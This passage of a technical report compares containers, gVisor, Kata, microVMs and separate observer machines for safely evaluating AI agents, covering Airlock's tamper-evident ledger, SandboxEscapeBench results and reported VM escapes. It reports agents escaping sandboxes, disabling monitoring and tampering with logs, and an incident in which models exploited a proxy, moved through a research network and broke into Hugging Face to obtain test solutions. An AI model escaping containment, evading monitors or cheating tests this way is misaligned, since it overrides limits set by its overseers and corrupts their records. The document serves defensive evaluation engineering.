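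Winninger treats this container as a weaker boundary than the VM in the same system, since naive containers can be escaped and rootless Podman has had known vulnerabilities. The container is only for work that needs a GPU, where giving a VM direct control of the device would be too cumbersome. GPU access adds another weakness because the driver runs in the host's kernel. Winninger accepts that the sandbox can't contain an agent that compromises the driver. An evaluator whose tasks don't need a GPU can omit that access, which makes the container somewhat stronger than Winninger's. The system is a prototype, and Winninger's experiment tested code review, not the sandbox.

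### A temporary container for every task

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay safe when someone has tampered with what they read, remember or install. The benchmark has 496 base tasks, so evaluating the paper's twelve models once on each task takes 5,952 runs, not counting harder variants or repeats.

Each run uses a temporary Docker container. Before the agent starts, a setup program loads the task's materials, such as an inbox containing an email with a hidden instruction to steal bank details. The mail, web and banking services are local imitations, so the agent can send a message or transfer money without affecting anyone. The container is meant to keep one task's leftovers out of the next, make runs comparable and protect the host from destructive commands.

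Some attacks plant a false memory in one session and trigger it in another. Li and colleagues therefore preserve the state within a task and reset it between tasks. The environment can also record the processes, file changes and network connections that follow each tool call, so graders don't have to rely on the agent's own account.

A container suits most of these tasks, where the harm is a deleted file or a leaked fake password. The 110 tasks with poisoned skills are more demanding, because these add-on packages for agents come from public collections of real malicious skills. Across the twelve models, an average of 62 per cent of these tasks ended in an unsafe outcome, so harmful actions often took effect inside the containers. Other tasks are designed to make the agent run a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine stalls. Docker sets no process limit by default, so anyone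 repeating the benchmark should add one, and a VM around the containers would be a reasonable precaution.

AISI has published a plugin that runs Inspect's sandboxes on Kubernetes, and *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* presents it as a way to run agentic evaluations securely at scale. AISI designed the plugin around its own infrastructure and warns that other organisations may have to adapt it. Evaluators without a cluster can use *Collection of sandboxes for Inspect AI* to run each task in a rented sandbox at a cloud provider while Inspect stays on their own machine.

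Thousands of container configurations are too many to check by hand. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, offers a policy that makes the cluster reject any sandbox that is configured to run in privileged mode, runs as root or does not drop capabilities. The policy also covers the helper containers that run before or alongside the main one, where an attacker could otherwise hide a dangerous setting. Administrators can test the policy by submitting a sandbox that breaks its rules.

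### Start-up time, memory and density

A container has nothing to boot because the host's kernel is already running. Booting a full desktop VM for each of AgentCanary's 5,952 runs, at 25 seconds each, would take about 41 hours of machine time. Booting Firecracker microVMs instead, at 0.15 seconds each, would take about 15 minutes. Start-up time is therefore a good reason to choose containers over full VMs for short tasks, but a weak reason to choose them over microVMs.

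Containers have a clearer advantage in memory use. Suppose 50 agents each need 0.5 GiB most of the time and 2 GiB while compiling. When ten compile at once, the containers use 40 GiB in total. Fifty microVMs of 2 GiB each can end up holding 100 GiB, because a guest tends to keep memory it has used. A hypervisor can reclaim some of it, but the evaluator has to set that up.

Containers can also share cached files. If, for illustration, 50 runs read the same 1 GB of libraries from one image, the host can keep a single copy in memory, whereas separate virtual machines may each keep their own, for a total of 50 GB. The saving shrinks when every task uses a different image, so an evaluator should measure density with the real tasks.

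### How restrictions change the score

The lack of administrator rights, which Nagashima avoids by using a VM, can lower an agent's score. Suppose an agent would solve 60 of 100 tasks with administrator rights, but nine of those 60 require a system package that it can't install in the container. Its score drops to 51, and a reader who doesn't know about the restriction would underestimate the model's capability.

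Evaluators can install the packages in advance, but this makes the task easier if working out the missing dependency was part of it. A better safeguard is to run a known correct solution inside the same hardened container before testing any model. If that solution fails, evaluators should relax the setting, rewrite the task or move it to a VM. They should publish a list of the restrictions with the score.

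No setting safely lets a container load kernel modules, because they would enter the host's own kernel. Security tests that contain a deliberate kernel flaw have the same problem. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) conclude that containers can't safely provide such flaws and that using containers effectively rules out Windows targets. They recommend VMs for tests that include attacks on the system itself.

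Their review covers 18 testbeds for AI systems that attack computers. It lists nine that used VMs and three that used containers, and gives no type for the other six. All four testbeds with Windows targets used VMs. The VMs and containers counted here were the machines under attack. The agent may work on a separate machine, but the same technical limits apply to both.

The harness can start several services, such as a website and its database, side by side, so tasks that need them don't require nested containers. Nesting is necessary when the agent itself has to build or start containers. The usual method, running Docker inside Docker, often needs a privileged outer container, which removes much of the hardening. Of the two cloud providers in the *Collection of sandboxes for Inspect AI*, Daytona uses this method to support tasks with several services, and Modal doesn't support such tasks.

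Restrictions can also make an agent look safer than it is. AgentCanary has one score for whether harm occurred and another for whether the agent recognised the danger. An agent that tries to overwrite a system file in a read-only container causes no harm, so it could do well on the first score. Li and colleagues set up their environment so that the unsafe outcome is reachable. A safety evaluator who hardens the container has to check that the outcome is still reachable, or count attempts as well as results.

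### gVisor and Kata Containers

gVisor and Kata Containers both start like ordinary containers but reduce the agent's contact with the host's kernel. gVisor, the substitute kernel, handles the agent's system calls itself and makes its own, narrower set of calls to the host. Agent Sandbox's guide to gVisor states that the container never touches the host's kernel directly. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* is more cautious and describes gVisor as handling most system calls and limiting direct access.

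gVisor belongs on the container side of the line because it is still a process on the host's kernel. An agent would normally have to defeat gVisor first and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses. That is a much smaller target than an ordinary container offers, and *AI Code Sandboxes* puts gVisor in a class of its own, alongside containers, microVMs and full VMs.

Kata Containers runs each container, or a small group of them, inside a lightweight VM with its own kernel, so it belongs with the VMs. Winninger also describes it as effectively the VM option with an extra management layer. Google Cloud offers a microVM sandbox with the same basic structure and rates its isolation as stronger than gVisor's.

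In a post about agent training at Tencent, the developers of gVisor (2026) claim that it has lower start-up and resource overhead than microVMs. They also argue that microVMs must run directly on physical machines, while gVisor works inside ordinary cloud VMs. Google Cloud's microVMs, however, run inside another VM through nested virtualization, so this second advantage applies mainly where a cloud provider doesn't offer that feature.

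gVisor's main drawback is compatibility. Its developers acknowledge that a rewritten kernel interface needs rigorous validation, especially when agents may run any project. Another post from gVisor (2026), published eight days before the Tencent one, shows several agent programs running under it, including OpenClaw, the main one in AgentCanary. Some compilers or debuggers that an agent starts may still fail, so evaluators should also run their known solutions under gVisor.

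The developers consider gVisor better suited to GPU work than microVMs, while Winninger considers its GPU support experimental and behind current drivers. Both can be right, because Winninger was choosing a set-up for one laptop and could give an ordinary container direct access to the GPU.

Kata runs a real Linux kernel, so it is the better choice for tasks that depend on unusual kernel features. An evaluator can also let the agent load modules into the guest's kernel if that kernel permits it. Catalyst Cloud's *Security* suggests confirming that gVisor is active by printing the kernel's messages from inside the sandbox and comparing them with the expected output.

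## The case for separate evaluation and observer machines

An agent with root in a virtual machine can disable any recorder or firewall running inside it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment with an agent that breaks into virtual machines and copies itself between them. The researchers several times saw the agent rewrite its own code after a failed attempt. They therefore ran the firewall and the web proxy on the host, so that containment did not depend on anything inside a VM.

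Moving the recorder to the host protects it from an agent that controls only its guest, but not from one that escapes to the host. The recorder also reads data that the agent wrote, so a flaw in the recorder could give the agent a way onto the host. The observer layout avoids this by putting the recorder and the policy filter in a second machine, where they share neither the agent's kernel nor the host's. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such controls are only as strong as the isolation between them and the agent. It notes that audits after recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

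A separate observer machine is meant to keep the record, the credentials and the network rules intact after the agent's VM has been taken over, though it doesn't make the VM any harder to take over.

### One web request through an observer VM

Malware laboratories use a simple form of this layout that needs only standard software. The evaluation VM has one virtual network card, connected to an internal network shared only with the observer VM. The observer has a second card connected to the internet, but it doesn't forward packets between the two cards. Traffic reaches the internet only if a program on the observer accepts it and makes a new request of its own. The observer runs a DNS server, a filtering web proxy and a packet capture program that saves every packet from the evaluation VM.

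Suppose the agent repairing the Python project needs a library from the evaluator's private package index, which requires an access token. The request goes through these steps:

1. The package installer asks the proxy to connect it to the index and gives the site's name.
2. The proxy checks the name against the evaluator's list. It then looks up the address, refuses it if it belongs to a private network, and connects to the exact address it checked. A second lookup could return a different, forbidden address.
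3. The installer starts an encrypted session, and its opening message names the site it wants. The proxy breaks off if this name differs from the one in step 1.
4. The proxy opens the encryption. It presents a certificate for the index that the observer issued itself. The installer accepts it because the evaluator added the observer's signing certificate to the VM's image. The proxy sets up a second encrypted session with the real index.
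5. The proxy can now read the request. It logs the request, replaces a placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.
6. The proxy decrypts the reply, removes any copy of the token, and returns the library through the first encrypted session.

The readable request, with the real token in it, exists only in the observer's memory and at the index. Ghosh's proxy makes the same checks on addresses and site names, but it runs on the host.

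Some programs accept only a preset certificate, so they fail at step 4. The evaluator can let their connections through unopened, but the observer records little more than the site, the time and the amount of data, and it can't insert a credential. An evaluator who wants a full record should open every connection the task allows and note the exceptions.

Packet capture adds little readable content to the record because most of what it saves is encrypted. That content comes from the proxy's log. But the capture also shows attempts that never reached the proxy, such as a connection to a bare IP address, and these can reveal that an agent was looking for a way around the proxy. The name server also needs a strict list, because an agent can hide data in the names it looks up.

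An observer that also has to record what the agent does to its own files must provide the agent's disk.

### OpenShell's supervisor and sandbox

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source program for running agents under access rules, comes close to the observer layout. Its central part, the supervisor, checks the agent's outgoing requests. *How OpenShell Works*, an older NVIDIA description, describes the supervisor as running inside each sandbox, where it launches the agent as a restricted process. In that design, an agent that broke out of its restrictions would have been in the same sandbox as the program enforcing them.

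NVIDIA says that in the current design, the supervisor runs outside the agent's workload. It can let an agent read from a service while blocking writes to it. It also keeps the real credentials and inserts them only after a request has passed its checks.

Abdollahi and colleagues describe a sandbox that contains the agent and a small, unprivileged program called the broker. The broker intercepts the agent's network calls and forwards them to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which makes the real connections and relays the data. Disabling the broker doesn't give the agent network access, because the sandbox's only route to the network is the channel to the supervisor.

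The file rules are weaker because they depend on the kernel the agent runs on. The broker applies them inside the sandbox through Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a process can open. By default, OpenShell runs the sandbox and the supervisor in separate containers on the same kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose both. Airlock, built by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the two in separate virtual machines.

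### How Airlock divides the work

Normally, the host can read and change everything in a VM's memory. In a confidential VM, the hardware protects the memory and processor state from the host and the hypervisor. Airlock uses Arm's version, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which a small piece of trusted firmware controls what can access each VM's memory. The host still supplies the memory and decides when each VM runs. AMD and Intel also offer confidential VMs, but Airlock doesn't support them yet.

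Airlock uses two confidential VMs. The workload VM holds the agent, its tools and the broker, while the Airlock VM is the observer and holds the supervisor. The workload VM has no network card or disk that it can use on its own. Instead, the Airlock VM provides it with a virtual socket and a virtual file system through memory that only the two VMs can access. The firmware prevents the workload VM from sharing memory with the host, and neither VM can change this rule once it is in place.

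Network requests follow much the same path as in the gateway layout. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request, connects through the Airlock VM's own network card, and swaps the agent's fake credentials for real ones. Programs on the Airlock VM start every connection with the workload VM and accept none from it, so an agent that takes over the workload's kernel can't simply call other services on the observer.

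The agent's whole file system, including its operating system, is a folder on the Airlock VM. When the agent opens a test file, the workload VM's kernel sends a request to the Airlock VM, where a policy engine checks the path before the file server acts. The file server doesn't follow links that lead out of the folder. These rules apply to every process in the workload VM, including the broker, even if the agent takes over that VM's kernel.

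The rules can differ between users, but the policy engine relies on the workload's kernel to identify the user behind each request. An agent that controls this kernel can presumably claim to be root and open whatever root is allowed to open. An evaluator should therefore keep hidden tests out of the exported folder rather than rely on a rule that denies the agent's user access to them.

### A record that survives the observer

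A program in the Airlock VM, the agent ledger, records four kinds of event:

- the policies in force
- the decision on each file request
- each connection the agent opens
- each connection or name lookup that leaves the Airlock VM

It logs every file creation, renaming and deletion, but condenses reads and writes into one record per open file. Unpacking a large archive would otherwise fill the log with entries.

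Each record contains its number, the event and a fingerprint of the record before it. In simplified form, record $i$ is

$$r_i = (i,\ e_i,\ H(r_{i-1})),$$

where $e_i$ is the event and $H$ computes the fingerprint with SHA-256, a standard checksum. If someone alters record 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in record 41.

An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute every record from 40 onwards. The agent ledger therefore sends its records in batches, every two seconds by default, to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but doesn't change or remove old ones. Each batch has a combined fingerprint. An entry holds at most 8 KiB, so in a busy period some records stay on the Airlock VM, and the Azure ledger has only their number and their contribution to the fingerprint. Even when nothing happens, the agent ledger writes a record every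 ten seconds, so an evaluator can tell an idle agent from a recorder that has stopped.

A connection can't be undone once it has left the machine, so Airlock holds each new encrypted web (HTTPS) connection until the outside ledger confirms that it has recorded it. Airlock doesn't hold file operations, name lookups or unencrypted web requests, and the ledger doesn't record incoming traffic.

If an agent took over the Airlock VM at noon, it could erase records of the last few seconds of file operations, lookups and unencrypted requests, but not records of HTTPS connections already opened or anything that had reached the outside ledger. It would also hold the key for adding entries, so investigators could not rely on records from after noon. They would need other evidence to establish when the takeover happened.

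Someone outside the organisation can check which software produced the log, because the first record is an attestation. This is a statement signed by the platform that includes a fingerprint of the software the Airlock VM started with, and it is tied to the key used to write the entries. The attestation can't show that the software remained uncompromised afterwards.

### What Airlock trusts and what it leaves out

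Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent controls everything in the workload VM, including the kernel. They also assume that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be hostile and may cooperate with the agent. The second assumption is relevant even when evaluators own the host, because it covers an agent that has escaped to the host. Such an agent might find another way onto the network, but it still shouldn't be able to read the credentials in the Airlock VM or change the log.

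The design still relies on a good deal of trusted code. The processor, its firmware (including the changes made for Airlock) and everything in the Airlock VM, from its kernel to its policy engine, must work correctly. The user also has to choose sensible policies, and the outside ledger has to be as permanent as Microsoft claims.

The guarantees don't cover physical attacks or flaws in the hardware or firmware. They also don't cover denial of service, since the host can always refuse to run either VM. Airlock also leaves some hidden channels open. For example, an agent and a hostile host could still signal each other through the timing of certain operations. Data on the disk needs separate protection against a host that alters it or restores an old copy.

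The exclusion most relevant to evaluators is the misuse of permitted services. If the policy allows access to a public code site, the agent can download the published fix or upload data there without breaking the policy that Airlock enforces. The observer may have recorded the connection, but someone still has to decide whether the agent cheated.

### Measurements from a prototype board

No commercial processor with Arm's CCA was available when the researchers built Airlock, so they used an emulator to check that it worked. They measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost board that lacks the feature and imitates it in software. The researchers call the results a best-effort approximation. The figures give a rough idea of how much sending everything through a second VM slows the system, but they don't test the hardware protection.

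| Measurement | Compared with | Result for Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between the two VMs | 38.5 microseconds when the host passes the signals | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and echo | 35.3 microseconds inside one VM | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256 KB message and echo | 171.8 microseconds inside one VM | 374.5 microseconds |
| Socket throughput | Two programs inside one VM | 51 to 70 per cent lower |
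| Reading files already cached in memory | A VM with its own disk | Within 1 per cent |
| Writing 4 KB blocks directly to disk | A VM with its own disk | 13 per cent lower throughput |
| Writing 4 KB blocks and waiting for the disk to confirm each | A VM with its own disk | 35 per cent lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |

The loss of socket throughput is less serious for internet traffic, because even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits a second, is faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card. The slow confirmed writes would matter more in a task built around a database, because databases often wait for the disk before they report a change as saved.

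The researchers also ran the OpenClaw agent on 12 benchmark tasks, six times each per set-up. The average task took 85.7 seconds with all of OpenShell in one VM and 91.4 seconds with Airlock, an increase of 7 per cent. Work done on the machine itself took 33 per cent longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Part of the slowdown may have occurred because the workload VM had only two processor cores and 2 GB of memory, while the single VM had three cores and 3 GB.

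Turning on the ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, about 11 per cent above the single VM. Each new HTTPS connection took an extra 259 milliseconds, and a task opened about 15 of them. Logging the file operations added less than a tenth of a second per task.

These delays are small enough for most evaluations, and an evaluator can extend the time limit to match. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct, so the experiment can't show whether Airlock changes scores.

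### The observer as a target

The observer is an obvious target because it has the credentials and the route to the internet, and it must read names, web requests and file paths that the agent chose.

In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked a proxy that fetched and stored software packages. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to exploit software flaws, in an environment with no direct internet access where the proxy was the only permitted network service (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to get further into OpenAI's research network, until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the test's solutions. The Stack points out that, by OpenAI's account, the weakness was in a service deliberately given to the agents, not in the design of the sandboxes.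 In its later technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The incident shows that putting a proxy between an agent and the internet is not enough. But it isn't a reason to avoid separate observers, because much of the damage depended on what the models could reach from the proxy. An evaluator can block the observer's access to other internal machines and use a firewall outside the observer to limit its connections to the few addresses the task needs. An agent that takes over the observer could still misuse those sites and any tokens stored on the observer, so the tokens should be valid for one run only. If a task needs only known packages, the observer can keep a local copy of them and needs no internet connection.

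Keeping the observer's own software small also helps, though small programs can still contain mistakes. Airlock's file server adds about 2,200 lines of code and its policy engine about 550, although both run on a full Linux kernel. A general-purpose package proxy is probably far larger.

### One hypervisor under both machines

Two ordinary VMs on one computer depend on the same hypervisor. An agent that compromises the hypervisor gains control of the host and can then read the observer's memory and rewrite its log. An observer VM is no better against this attack than a recorder on the host.

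A separate observer VM helps against two easier attacks. The agent can't simply switch off the recorder, as it could if the recorder ran in the agent's own VM. If the agent exploits a flaw in the recorder or the proxy, it gains control of the observer VM but must still defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. Sending records to another computer as they are made also protects the earlier part of the log if the host is compromised. This needs no special hardware, and evaluators should do it in any layout.

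Airlock takes the hypervisor out of the trusted code, but both of its VMs still rely on the same processor and firmware. Airlock adds 629 lines to that firmware, and a mistake in them could affect both VMs. The firmware has a much narrower job than a host's operating system and hypervisor, so there should be less in it to attack. Nobody has yet reported testing Airlock against a capable agent.

### More parts to configure

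Using two machines gives the evaluator more settings to get wrong. Someone might leave a second network card attached to the evaluation VM, allow the observer to forward packets, or write filter rules for IPv4 and forget IPv6. Such a mistake is especially harmful because any agent traffic that bypasses the observer goes unrecorded, so the log would show no sign of a problem.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by building both machines from one stored template and testing the pair before each run. A short script in the evaluation VM can try a direct connection, an IPv6 connection and a lookup of an unlisted name. All three should fail, and the observer should record any attempts that reach it. OpenShell includes a tool that checks a policy with formal logic. According to NVIDIA, it can either prove that the permissions stay within the operator's limit or identify an action that exceeds it. Such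 a tool checks only the permissions it is given, so it wouldn't find a forgotten network card.

Good security engineering also takes time away from research. OpenAI reports that meeting stricter standards for its research environments took substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delays. That work went well beyond adding observer machines, but a small evaluation team would also have to trade research time for security.

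Each run can have its own observer, or all runs can share one. If each observer needs 1 GiB of memory, separate observers for 50 runs add 50 GiB to the 100 GiB that the runs' microVMs already use. A shared observer would save most of that extra memory, but an agent that took it over could reach the tokens and records of the other 49 runs, and a fault in it would stop all 50 runs. Separate observers are safer when the agents might attack, while a shared one is reasonable for routine tasks without valuable credentials.

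### Separate physical hosts

An evaluator can put the observer on a separate computer, connected to the agent's host by a single cable. An agent that escapes its VM and takes over its host must still attack the observer over the network. Because the two computers share no hypervisor, memory or processor, this setup also removes many of the hidden channels that Airlock leaves open.

The agent can still attack the proxy, which has to process the same requests whichever machine it runs on. A management network that connects both computers could also give an escaped agent a route between them. Physical separation requires a second machine, space and maintenance, and serving the agent's whole disk over a network cable would probably be slower than sharing memory. Separation seems most worthwhile for tests in which an agent is told to attack a hypervisor, because the evaluator has to plan for the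 loss of the host.

NVIDIA's Sentry monitor is a compromise between using one computer and using two. It runs on the company's BlueField-4, a network processor installed alongside the server's main processors. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), one of NVIDIA's server designs puts the BlueField-4 on the path between the agent and its model, where it can monitor activity independently of the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes Sentry as an optional part of the platform that includes OpenShell.

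NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry can contain a threat within milliseconds. That would be faster than any human reviewer, but Sentry must first detect the threat. Sentry also requires supported hardware, so many evaluators cannot use it.

Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving the Airlock VM's work onto a processor of this kind. This would put the policies, credentials and log on hardware separate from both the agent's VM and the host. The design would still have to protect the memory that the server and the card use to exchange data, and prevent the agent from bypassing the card.

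## How much harder a virtual machine is to escape than a container

Nobody has published a trial in which the same agents attack well-configured containers and well-configured VMs under the same limits, so we can't quantify how much harder a VM is to escape. The belief that it is harder comes from comparing the code an agent can reach in each case. A large test of container escapes and a few reported attacks on VMs show how far we can rely on that comparison.

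### The code on each path

Linux has more than 300 system calls, and Docker's default filter allows most of them. Some of the allowed calls reach a lot of kernel code because they serve many drivers or file systems. A serious flaw in any of that code may let an agent in a container take control of the host in one step.

In a VM, the guest's kernel handles the agent's system calls, so the agent can escape only through a flaw in the host code that serves the guest.

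| Trusted code on the host | Reachable from a container | Reachable from a VM | Worst result of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| General system-call code in the kernel | Yes, where the filter permits | Not directly | Control of the host |
| Device emulation in QEMU or Firecracker | No | Yes, for each attached device | Control of one process on the host |
| KVM | Not normally | Yes | Control of the host |
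| Network code in the kernel | Yes | Yes, if the guest has a network card | Control of the host |

Device emulation runs in an ordinary program on the host. If that program has few permissions, an agent that takes it over still needs another flaw to control the host. Firecracker's jailer restricts the program's permissions. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls the jailer a second line of defence, but also announces a flaw in it that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Three months later, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a flaw in Firecracker's virtual-device code. An agent with root in the guest could have used it to crash the hypervisor process and possibly to run code on the host. A microVM has much less device code than a full VM, but evaluators still have to keep it up to date.

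### KVM is part of the host's kernel

*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that KVM manages the guest's memory and privileged processor operations inside the host's kernel, while QEMU supplies the virtual devices from outside the kernel. A VM therefore narrows the agent's path to the host's kernel, but that kernel is still part of the trusted code.

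KVM fixes also arrive with kernel updates. One AWS update notice for Amazon Linux lists a fix for a KVM bug that a guest could trigger, alongside fixes for screen fonts and network tunnels. Evaluators who update QEMU but never restart the host into a new kernel will miss such fixes.

A VM's narrower path to the host still makes a large difference, because many kernel flaws lie in code that a guest can't reach on the host. In May 2026, AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) described a group of flaws that let ordinary users gain extra privileges on some configurations. A later AWS bulletin (2026) added a related flaw in a kernel module that Amazon Linux doesn't include. Each time a flaw like this appears, an evaluator using containers has to check quickly which modules the host has loaded and which calls the filter permits. In a single-use VM, the same flaw at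 most gives the agent control of the guest's kernel, which the evaluator already assumes the agent can get.

Neither a container nor a virtual machine prevents every leak through shared hardware. Abudraham and colleagues found that a program in one container or virtual machine can sometimes infer activity in another from the speed of access to shared storage.

### What SandboxEscapeBench measured

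Marchand and colleagues released the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. It has 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness that the researchers added to a container system. Four scenarios involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software that runs a container and its settings, and six involve the kernel. Every container runs inside a VM, and an agent succeeds if it retrieves a secret text from the VM's file system.

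The researchers gave nine models five attempts at each scenario. Each attempt had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The agents knew they had to escape but not which weakness was present. Three security experts independently rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5, and their ratings agreed closely.

| Difficulty | Scenarios | Result for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
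|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | High success rates |
| 3 | 7 | 40 per cent for each model |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | No successes |

Opus 4.5's overall success rate was 49 per cent, though a later part of the paper gives 56 per cent. A model that succeeded in all 30 attempts at levels 1 and 2, and in 14 of the 35 at level 3, would have the same 49 per cent rate. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 18 per cent.

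Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reported that the models solved no kernel-level exploits, but Marchand and colleagues report some success on the harder kernel tasks, along with complete failure at levels 4 and 5. The six kernel scenarios are rated 2, 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5, so the successes must have been among the four rated 2 or 3. An evaluator who relied on the press account would have overestimated the protection that an unpatched kernel gives.

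These percentages show how often agents escape once an evaluator has made a configuration mistake or missed a patch. They don't measure the chance of escape from a well-maintained container, because every scenario contained a weakness that the researchers knew an attacker could exploit. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* says the mistakes used in the easiest scenarios can easily arise in improvised evaluation harnesses. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to make hundreds.

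The researchers made mistakes of their own while building the benchmark, and models found four unintended escape routes. Two used default login details left on the outer VM, and the other two used a different kernel flaw from the one under test. An old kernel often has several known flaws, so fixing only the most famous one may achieve little.

A model with a low score may still be able to escape. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 per cent of its attempts, compared with 50 per cent for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent. But it also stopped trying before its budget ran out in 92 per cent of its failures, and it often asked for proof of authorisation. It might have escaped more often if hostile instructions had supplied a convincing authorisation.

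### Newer models and the limits of the benchmark

Within two months of publication, the researchers tested several newer models with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario, including those at levels 4 and 5, in at least one of five attempts at each. It failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the agent's exploit had broken it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed in about a third of their attempts.

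Part of this improvement may come from the token budget, which was 40 times larger. In the original tests, each doubling of the budget raised success by roughly the same amount. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who gives a current model a large budget should expect it to find a known weakness in a container.

Across the newer models, 75 failed escape attempts ended with a broken sandbox, and in 18 of them the whole outer VM stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That holds only if someone investigates, and a harness that restarts crashed environments automatically would give the agent another attempt.

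SandboxEscapeBench did not test hypervisors. Agents succeeded as soon as they reached the outer VM's files, so they had no reason to attack that VM's boundary. The results therefore can't show how much harder a VM is to escape than a container. The paper cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which treats a hypervisor as the minimum for strong isolation and recommends running a container inside the VM to remove unnecessary privileges.

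### One tester and one machine

In August 2026, a tester at a security company told an agent to attack a VM. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that the agent escaped an ordinary QEMU/KVM machine three times as the tester added patches, but did not escape Firecracker in the time allowed.

One escape disproves the claim that no agent can leave a VM, but it is much weaker evidence of how often agents would escape elsewhere. The tester used an older Linux release that receives fixes slowly, which clearly helped the agent. The tester had also switched off the host's protections against processor flaws, but this probably did not decide the result, because the agent tried to exploit those flaws and got nothing reliable from them.

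The count of three is generous, because the tester reports that the first attempt crashed the host before the agent had completed an escape. The agent also started outside the VM and logged in to it, because the tester expected crashes and wanted the agent to survive them. This gave the agent a chance to cheat, although the tester could inspect the finished exploit for signs of cheating. An evaluator would want someone else to repeat the test with the agent confined from the start.

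The Firecracker result is even weaker evidence because it comes from a single test. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of escaping in the time allowed would fail to escape in half of such tests. The agent in this test also froze the host, so it had reached flawed code there even though it couldn't turn the flaw into an escape.

### A Firecracker escape through the network code

Two months later, a researcher did escape from Firecracker. Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes, had offered up to $1 million in prizes for breaking its sandbox. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes Vercel's system, which runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM and relies on the microVM as the security boundary. During the contest, the researcher, Paulos Yibelo, found a flaw that let a guest read small pieces of the host's memory,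 and he later developed it into a full escape on a test machine.

According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, the flaw was in the host kernel's network code, which processes packets that guests send, and not in Firecracker or KVM. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that kernel developers traced it back to a Linux version from 2008. Firecracker's small size didn't protect against the flaw because the flawed code was outside Firecracker.

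Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without the jailer, so taking over the hypervisor process immediately gave him full control of the host. The jailer would have limited what he could do after taking over the process. AWS said the flaw did not affect its own cloud services.

An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reasoning in Yibelo's research, and using it cost less than $700. A skilled researcher had built the system around the model, so this doesn't mean that an unaided agent can escape from Firecracker for $700. But it suggests that the cost of looking for such flaws no longer deters many attackers.

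Bounties suggest that VM escapes are still rare and valuable. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that Vercel paid Yibelo $50,000, the most its rules allowed for one report, and that Google paid another researcher $250,000 for a different KVM escape. By comparison, an agent could exploit a badly configured container in SandboxEscapeBench for about a dollar. But this gap overstates how much harder a VM is to escape, because the VM researchers had to discover new flaws, while the benchmark used known ones.

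### Making a virtual machine harder to leave

After the August test, Trail of Bits recommended hypervisors with little exposed code, Linux releases with rapid updates, limits on how long an agent can run, and a clean environment for each use. It also recommended minimal privileges, logging and active monitoring.

Removing devices is often the easiest of these measures. An agent that repairs a Python project from the command line needs a disk and a control channel, but not a display, a sound card or a USB port, each of which adds code that the agent could attack. It may not need a network card either. A guest without one, as in Tracekit Box, couldn't have sent packets through the network code that Yibelo exploited.

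Fast updates shorten the time an agent has to exploit a published flaw. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, Linux developers merged the fix for the October flaw on 14 October. iTnews found that SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing theirs at the end of the month. During such a gap, an evaluator can remove the guests' network cards or postpone runs with the most capable agents. Updates can't fix unreported flaws, and some published fixes reach older Linux releases late because nobody recognised them as security fixes.

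A time limit works because difficult escapes take many steps. In the August test, the agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch. An evaluator can limit the Python repair to half an hour without affecting most scores, but a test of week-long software projects has to give the agent as much time as an attacker would want. Token limits have a similar effect and drawback.

A clean environment for each run makes the time limit more effective, because an agent can't continue a half-finished attack from the previous run. Evaluators should also make sure that the agent can't leave notes for later runs in a shared package cache or code repository.

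Monitoring should cover crashes. If a host freezes during an agent run, the cause could be a hardware fault, but agents caused such freezes in both the August test and the longer benchmark runs. It makes sense to stop the batch, keep the affected disk and look at the agent's last commands before restarting anything.

### Combining barriers

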